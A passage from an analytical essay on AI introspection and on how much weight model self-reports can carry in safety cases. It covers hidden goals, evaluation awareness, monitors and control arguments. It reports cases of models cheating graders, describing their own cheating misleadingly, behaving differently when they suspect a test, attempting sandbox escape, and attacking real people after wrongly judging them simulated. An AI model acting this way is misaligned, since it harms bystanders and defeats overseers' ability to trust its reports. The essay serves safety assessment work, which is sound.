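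According to PRISM's summary, Graziano grants that language models have some of the relevant components, particularly at the level of concepts, but lack the stable, automatic self-models that people have. A model's account of itself can change with the prompt, the language or the character it plays, which supports his view.

The authorship results are the best counterexample to a broad version of Graziano's claim. In Qwen3.8-27B, the authorship mark was present at all 64 layers and in all 75 test messages, and it didn't fade as the message went on. The model also predicted the next word differently for its own messages without being asked about authorship. The mark is therefore stable and automatic, although it is a label for text and not a model of attention.

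Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, are more optimistic and argue that the largest models show early signs of monitoring and adjusting their own attention. They also see attention as an unusually good target for research, because experimenters can inspect and alter it in a neural network in ways they can't in a brain.

Their evidence for monitoring appears to come mainly from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which Graziano co-wrote. The researchers pushed a model's activations towards an irrelevant topic throughout its answer. In one case, they pushed Llama-3.3-70B's activations towards body positions while it was explaining probability. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability.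 It restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8 per cent of trials. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction reduced the rate of restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, while switching off random features did not reduce successful restarts.

But the model may have noticed the problem by reading its own words. When the researchers gave an undisturbed copy the same off-topic text, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the disturbed model. After a restart, the model stayed on topic better than it did after an equally long piece of ordinary on-topic text (relevance scores of 54.5 and 30.4), which is harder to explain. The wording of its correction may have helped, or some internal process may have resisted the disturbance. McKenzie and colleagues call the parallel with attention schema theory "suggestive rather than tight". They measured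 whether the text stayed on topic, which is at most an indirect sign of where the model was attending.

Models can also direct their attention through what they write. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) divided long documents into numbered segments and asked models to name the ones they needed. Software then hid the others. Gemma-4-31B attended to 46 per cent fewer tokens per answer, and its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. This is real control, but it only requires the model to judge which segments are relevant to the question, not to represent where its attention is.

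*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) reports that transformers performed better on several datasets with an added module that adjusts attention, but here too the researchers supplied the schema.

There is therefore no direct evidence that an ordinary language model represents its own attention and uses that representation for control. There is also no good evidence against this, because nobody appears to have run the necessary experiment.

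### An experiment that would test for an attention schema

Normandale and colleagues propose finding a variable that might be part of a self-model, disturbing it, and checking whether both the model's priorities and its reports shift as expected. The main difficulty is that attention brings information about whatever the model attends to into its activations. If a model attends to a passage about whales, researchers could use a probe to detect information about whales in its activations and infer where it was attending, even if the model had no representation of its own attention.

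The experiment could avoid this problem as follows:

1. Give the model five labelled lists of random words and ask it to copy one. The words change on every trial, so they don't reveal which list the model is attending to.
2. Partway through, edit the attention scores to pull attention towards another list for a few tokens. Supply the correct words during this period, so that the visible text shows no sign of the disturbance.
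3. Measure how quickly attention returns to the right list. In other trials, ask the model which list it was just attending to.
4. Use some of the trials to find directions in the activations that track where attention is. In new trials, edit the activations along these directions so that they wrongly indicate that attention never left the right list.

If the model has an attention schema, the final edit should have two effects. Attention should return more slowly, because the controller doesn't register that it has moved, and the model should be more likely to deny that it moved. If the edit changes only the reports or only the control of attention, the directions contribute to that function but not the other. If it changes neither, the probe has found a trace that the model doesn't use.

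As a control, the experimenters would need to make an edit of equal size along directions fitted to scrambled labels, as in Eftekharizadeh's study. They would also have to check that the model could still answer questions about the words in the lists. Even a positive result would not show that the schema is simplified. To test that, they could split the model's attention between two lists. If the schema represents attention as directed at a single object, the model should name only one list, however they word the question.

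A negative result would be less informative, because the experimenters might have chosen the wrong layers or attention heads.

### What counts as introspection

Some of the disagreement about these results is over what "introspection" means. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan propose a lightweight definition, which requires only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They take no position on how human introspection works. The best argument for such a liberal definition is that people may not meet a stricter one.

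Singh and colleagues describe two families of philosophical views of introspection. In the first, a system forms representations of its own representations, perhaps through a kind of inner sense. In the second, people learn about their own minds indirectly. They may infer their states much as they infer other people's, or answer "Do I believe it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain. When a model rates its confidence by drawing on what it knows about the subject, it is doing something like the second. Singh and colleagues criticize claims of the first kind and accept that the inferential kind is easier to satisfy.

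The philosopher Daria Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that current models do not introspect at all. The paper gives three arguments, each meant to be sufficient on its own.

One of Zakharova's arguments is that introspection needs a subject that persists over time. A language model's first-person writing doesn't show that it has such a subject, since a novelist can write the diary of a character who doesn't exist. The model rereads the conversation at each step, but Zakharova thinks this is not the right kind of continuity. Attention can also retrieve earlier activations, but in ordinary use these depend only on the same text, so they add little. Zakharova acknowledges that some people would accept a subject that exists only for a moment, and so doesn't rely on this argument alone.

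Another argument concerns mistakes about whose state a report describes. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong about what they feel, but it makes no sense for them to wonder whether the hungry person is somebody else. When a model judges its temperature setting from a piece of text, whether another model wrote that text is a sensible question. This is a strong objection to the temperature example. It applies less obviously to reports of injected concepts, because they can depend on activations that no outsider sees. Yet Lederman and Mahowald found that, at many layers, models were as likely to attribute an injection to another model as to themselves, so private information doesn't guarantee that a model will attribute a state correctly.

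Zakharova's last argument is that a functional definition of introspection is too broad. A phone that displays its battery level gives an accurate report with the right kind of cause, and nobody thinks the phone introspects. Someone who favours the functional definition could accept this and say that introspection comes in degrees, and that the phone has it only to a low degree. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, whose account Zakharova also criticises, are somewhat stricter. They require a system to represent its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour.

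That requirement is close to the first half of attention schema theory. The authorship mark might meet it if a record of who wrote a message counts as a mental state. Comsa and Shanahan's definition doesn't include this requirement, so a report could count as introspective even if the model never used the reported state for anything else. These philosophers could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about which rows describe introspection.

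## What self-reports can support in a safety case

Safety case writers need to know how much a model's statement changes the probability of a specific claim, such as that the model has no hidden goal, but they don't have to settle what counts as introspection. The change in probability depends on how often models make the same statement when the claim is false.

### Four kinds of safety argument

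In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that measures such as monitoring would stop it (control), that it would not try even though it could (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisors judge it to be safe (deference). Self-reports can be used in all four kinds of argument.

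| Argument | Premise that may depend on a self-report | Evidence that doesn't need one |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model did its best on the capability tests. | Test results after experts train it to do the task |
| Control | The model's written reasoning would reveal a harmful plan. | Monitors that check only actions, limits on access |
| Trustworthiness | The model has no harmful goals and acts the same when nobody is watching. | Conduct in realistic tests and in use, internal readings |
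| Deference | The advisor gives its honest judgment. | Its record on questions with known answers |

Control arguments need self-reports the least. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, concerns an agent used inside a company that might leak sensitive data. A team of testers builds models that try to leak data, and the developer measures whether the safeguards stop them. The argument allows for the agent having bad intentions, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent denies having them.

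More recent frameworks combine several kinds of argument. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests suggest the model isn't inclined to it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. The last claim relies most on what the model writes, so it fails if the model can plan without writing the plan down.

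Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, divides the problem in two:

risk = chance that the model attempts a harmful action × chance that the attempt succeeds

If there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and a 10 per cent chance that a misaligned model would evade the monitors, the risk is 0.2 per cent. Self-reports are mainly evidence about the first chance, but both estimates may be wrong for the same reason. A model that hides its reasoning well could pass the alignment tests and also evade the monitors. If both estimates were five times too low, the risk would be 5 per cent, 25 times the original figure. Tests of models' covert abilities matter a great deal because Anthropic uses them as evidence for both estimates.

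One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. The report gives four kinds of support for this claim: experience with earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, the details of the training process, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. The first three would still provide some support even if every self-report in the assessment were worthless.

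The same document includes Claude's review of the argument. Readers can check for themselves any gap that Claude points out. But if they give weight to Claude's approval only because Claude approved, they are deferring to an advisor with the same developer as the models under review.

### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated the risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that follows the assessment section by section, tentatively agrees with the rating. The evidence it covers can be sorted by where it comes from:

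| Source | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Cheating during training, conduct in pilot use, an automated behavioural audit, attempts to escape a sandbox, tests by AISI |
| Internal readings | Scores based on interpretability tools |
| The model's own statements | Written reasoning, remarks about graders, automated interviews |

Most of the evidence about misalignment is behavioural, and Mowshowitz discusses the interviews under model welfare, not alignment. The assessment therefore doesn't seem to rest on the model's denial of bad intentions.

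Self-reports can still get into behavioural evidence unnoticed, because a transcript includes the model's account of what it did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The model described these solutions so convincingly that peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader, but the code showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the model's descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference mattered.

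Behaviour also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in September 2026, when it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

In an incident of this kind at AISI in July, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or services they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

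An assessor who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have heard the right answer about harm. But asking a model about harm can make it consider something that plays little part in its decisions while it works. Similarly, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 about line length made it produce a number that its line breaks did not depend on. To use such an answer in a safety case, the assessor would need evidence that the model acts on it.

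Outside reviewers could verify only part of Anthropic's evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested what Mythos 5.2 can do in AI research, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, so it could find weak steps in the August argument about misalignment but couldn't check the evidence behind them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers report that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

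### When the model suspects a test

Behavioural tests are informative only if the model would behave similarly outside them. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may not have believed it was being evaluated, and may have acted the same even if it did. But because it considered the possibility so often, an assessor can be confident in hardly any of the runs that it took the situation to be real.

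In Anthropic's behavioural audit, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings of the model's internals connected its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). As cheema points out, these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

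peralice's experiment gives a rough idea of the size in one case. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

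Suppose, though, that these rates held more widely, and that an assessor sees ten independent runs without cheating. A model that cheats in 34 per cent of runs would produce ten clean ones with a probability of 0.66<sup>10</sup>, or 1.6 per cent. If it recognised the test and cheated in only 7 per cent of runs, the probability would be 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or 48 per cent. The transcripts would look the same in both cases, but an assessor who initially thought the model equally likely to cheat or never to cheat should put the chance that it cheats at about 2 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second.

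A model's remarks about tests can warn an assessor of this problem, but the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the problem is absent. Researchers have found signs of test awareness inside models that never mentioned a test, and *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Mythos as adjusting its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning. The same post reports that Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

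One remedy is to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, alongside tests of sabotage in which models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Another is to suppress a model's representation of a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse, as Anthropic's researchers did when testing Sonnet 4.5 for blackmail. This measures the direction and size of the effect that recognising a test has on behaviour, at least for the representations they managed to suppress.

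### What a "yes" and a "no" are worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a self-report supports a hypothesis:

likelihood ratio = chance of the report if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50 per cent suspicion has odds of 1. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the suspicion, one below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

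In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 detected about 20 per cent of injected concepts and gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials. If its true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be about 5 per cent (0.97<sup>100</sup>), so 3 per cent is a reasonable upper bound.

A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.20 ÷ 0.03, or about 6.7. It would raise a 50 per cent probability that someone has injected a concept to at least 87 per cent, and a 1 per cent probability to at least 6 per cent.

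A "no" is much weaker evidence than a "yes". The model answers "no" in 80 per cent of injection trials and in practically all sham trials, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.8. A "no" therefore lowers a 50 per cent probability of injection only to about 44 per cent. For a single "no" to cut the odds of injection to a tenth of their prior value, the model would have to detect at least 90 per cent of injections.

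A tester might hope to make up for this by asking ten times. If the ten answers are independent, their ratios multiply to 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 0.11, and the suspicion falls to about 10 per cent. But if one systematic error lies behind all ten, the last nine add nothing and the suspicion stays at 44 per cent. There are also cases in between. Suppose that a share *s* of injections is of a kind the model never reports, and that it reports each of the others with probability *d* whenever someone asks:

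likelihood ratio of *n* "no" answers = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

All three rows below have an average detection rate of 20 per cent.

| Never reported (*s*) | Detection rate for the rest (*d*) | Suspicion after one "no" | Suspicion after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 44% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 44% |

The ratio can't fall below *s*, however many times the tester asks. Researchers can't estimate *s* from the average detection rate alone. They would have to inject each concept many times and count the concepts the model never detects.

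Repeated questioning can also make a "yes" look like stronger evidence than it is. If a tester asks ten independent questions and gets one "yes" and nine "no" answers, the combined likelihood ratio could be as low as 1.2, because the nine denials almost cancel the admission. A safety case that quotes an answer should therefore state how many times the tester asked.

Ferrara's models answered "yes" almost equally often whether or not anyone had altered them. The ratio of the two rates is about 1, so collecting more of these reports would not help show whether a model had been altered.

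### Injected concepts and hidden goals

The rates measured in concept-injection experiments may not hold for hidden goals. Experimenters inject a concept at a strength that works well and ask about it while it is active, but a model may have learned a goal that affects its behaviour only in certain situations, and an interview may not be one of them. Lindsey also used a prompt to tell the model exactly what to look for, which an assessor can't do for a goal that nobody knows about.

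The model in that experiment also had nothing to gain from a false answer. A model with a harmful goal might deny having it in order to pursue it, or because training taught the model to deny such goals whether or not it has them. Either would bring the ratio for a denial close to 1, and possibly slightly above it. If models with a hidden goal always denied it, and 2 per cent of harmless models said something that sounded like an admission, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, and a denial would be very weak evidence that the model has a hidden goal.

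Reports about hidden objectives can do much better than 20 per cent under favourable conditions. After training on honest admissions, GPT-4.1 almost always admitted an objective it had been told to keep secret, and falsely admitted one in at most 1 per cent of runs. A denial from that model would be strong evidence that its instructions contained no secret objective, but much weaker evidence about goals it learned in training.

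### Conditions for using a self-report

The calculation requires two rates, both specific to the model and the kind of state in question. An assessor can obtain them only by meeting certain conditions.

The assessor has to check self-reports against something other than more self-reports. Ferrara argues that oversight methods based on a model's own testimony, including chain-of-thought monitoring and self-critique, need validation against an internal reference. The best reference is a state that the experimenters created, because they then know the right answer. If they can't create the state, they might use a probe, as long as they have tested it too.

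The validation has to cover the kind of state that the safety case is about. Models trained to report the activations of some neurons could not report those of others, so success at reporting injected concepts is weak evidence that a model can report its goals. To test reports of goals, researchers could train copies of a model to have various hidden objectives, train other copies on similar but harmless material, and interview them all. If 60 of 100 copies with an objective admitted it and 1 of 100 harmless copies falsely claimed one, a denial would be about 0.4 times as likely from a copy with an objective as from a harmless one (0.40 ÷ 0.99). A denial would then lower a 10 per cent probability of a hidden objective to about 4 per cent. This estimate would be better than one based on injected concepts but probably still optimistic, because researchers instil these goals quickly and deliberately,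 and goals that arise by accident over a long training run might be harder to report.

A safety case also needs enough sham trials to bound the false-alarm rate. If *n* sham trials produce no false alarms, the upper bound on that rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. With a detection rate of 20 per cent, 100 such trials support a ratio of 6.7 for a "yes", and a ratio of 100 would require about 1,500. The sham trials should use the same prompts as the real interviews, because prompt wording can greatly change both rates.

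Detection rates also go out of date, so a rate measured on last year's model is only a guess about this year's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening in new models, some faster than AISI expected.

Most of these checks require access to the model's weights or the ability to train copies of it. Apollo Research (2026) argued that outside evaluators need such access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in all of them. Without this access, outside evaluators must trust the developer's validation.

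### Training for the reassuring answer

If a developer rewards a model for saying that it has no harmful goals, models with such goals will learn to say so too. The probability of a denial then approaches 100 per cent whether or not the model has harmful goals, so the likelihood ratio approaches 1. The denial may be true, but it is no longer evidence about the model's goals.

A developer can select for reassuring self-reports without training on them, by interviewing several versions of a model and releasing the one with the most reassuring answers. Anthropic discusses this risk as "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people use it as a target. The remedy is to keep some questions and some readings of the model's internals out of all training and release decisions until the final assessment.

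Written reasoning is open to the same pressure. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it. OpenAI says that it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on its models' chains of thought for this reason. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". That pressure may not have made the reasoning misleading, but a safety case that relies on the reasoning would have to show that it didn't.

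Developers sometimes have good reason to train self-reports. OpenAI's confession training rewards an honest account whether the news is good or bad, so it widens the gap between how often a model gives a reassuring report when the report is true and how often it gives one when the report is false. Training can also make a reassuring statement true. When Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections, it became more honest in tasks where it was not asked to reflect. The evidence for that improvement is the model's behavior in those tasks. The reflections add no evidence, because the model would have learned to write them whether or not it became more honest.

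### Self-reports as leads

The case for self-reports is strongest when an overseer uses them to decide what to review. They take little effort to collect, they are available in ordinary use, and a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a problem, and that a follow-up question has the same detection and false-alarm rates as Lindsey's experiment. The model would report about 2 of the 10 problems and raise at most 30 false alarms. A reviewer who read only those 32 or so conversations would find a problem in about one in 16, compared with one in 100 if they read at random. The other eight or so problems would be in conversations that weren't flagged, so the reviewer shouldn't treat those conversations as safe.

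OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor caught more when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies. The replies don't need to be introspective to help, because even a false account gives the monitor more claims to compare with the record.

Contradictions between a model's statements are useful in the same way. AISI found that Mythos Preview was much more likely than Opus 4.6 to give outputs that were misleading in light of its own written reasoning. An overseer who sees both the reasoning and the output can investigate the mismatch without first deciding which is accurate.

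Using a self-report to end an investigation is riskier. In peralice's example, the grader correctly raised an alarm, but the model's description of its own work nearly led a careful reader to dismiss the alarm.

### Errors in internal readings

Internal readings are unreliable too, as the false descriptions from autoencoders show. The 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 depends on a judge's interpretation of such readings. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. If assessors check self-reports against faulty readings, they may approve bad reports and reject good ones.

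The objection is weaker where experimenters created the state, because they know what they did without a reading. Elsewhere it applies fully, and readings should meet the same conditions as self-reports. A probe for deception also needs a measured detection rate, sham cases and a test on the kind of deception at issue, and it loses its value if the developer trains the model to satisfy it.

Two unreliable sources can provide more evidence than one if they fail in different cases. Suppose that a probe detects 60 per cent of hidden goals with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and that the model admits to 20 per cent of them and never makes a false admission. If their misses are independent, a negative reading and a denial together lower the probability of a hidden goal from 50 per cent to 24 per cent. But the model may be able to admit only to goals that the probe would also detect. In that case,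 the denial adds nothing to the negative reading, which alone lowers the probability to 29 per cent.

Self-reports can be useful even where good probes exist. Researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can train a probe, but they can ask a model an open question without having a specific problem in mind. An unexpected answer could be the first sign of a problem that nobody had thought to build a probe for.
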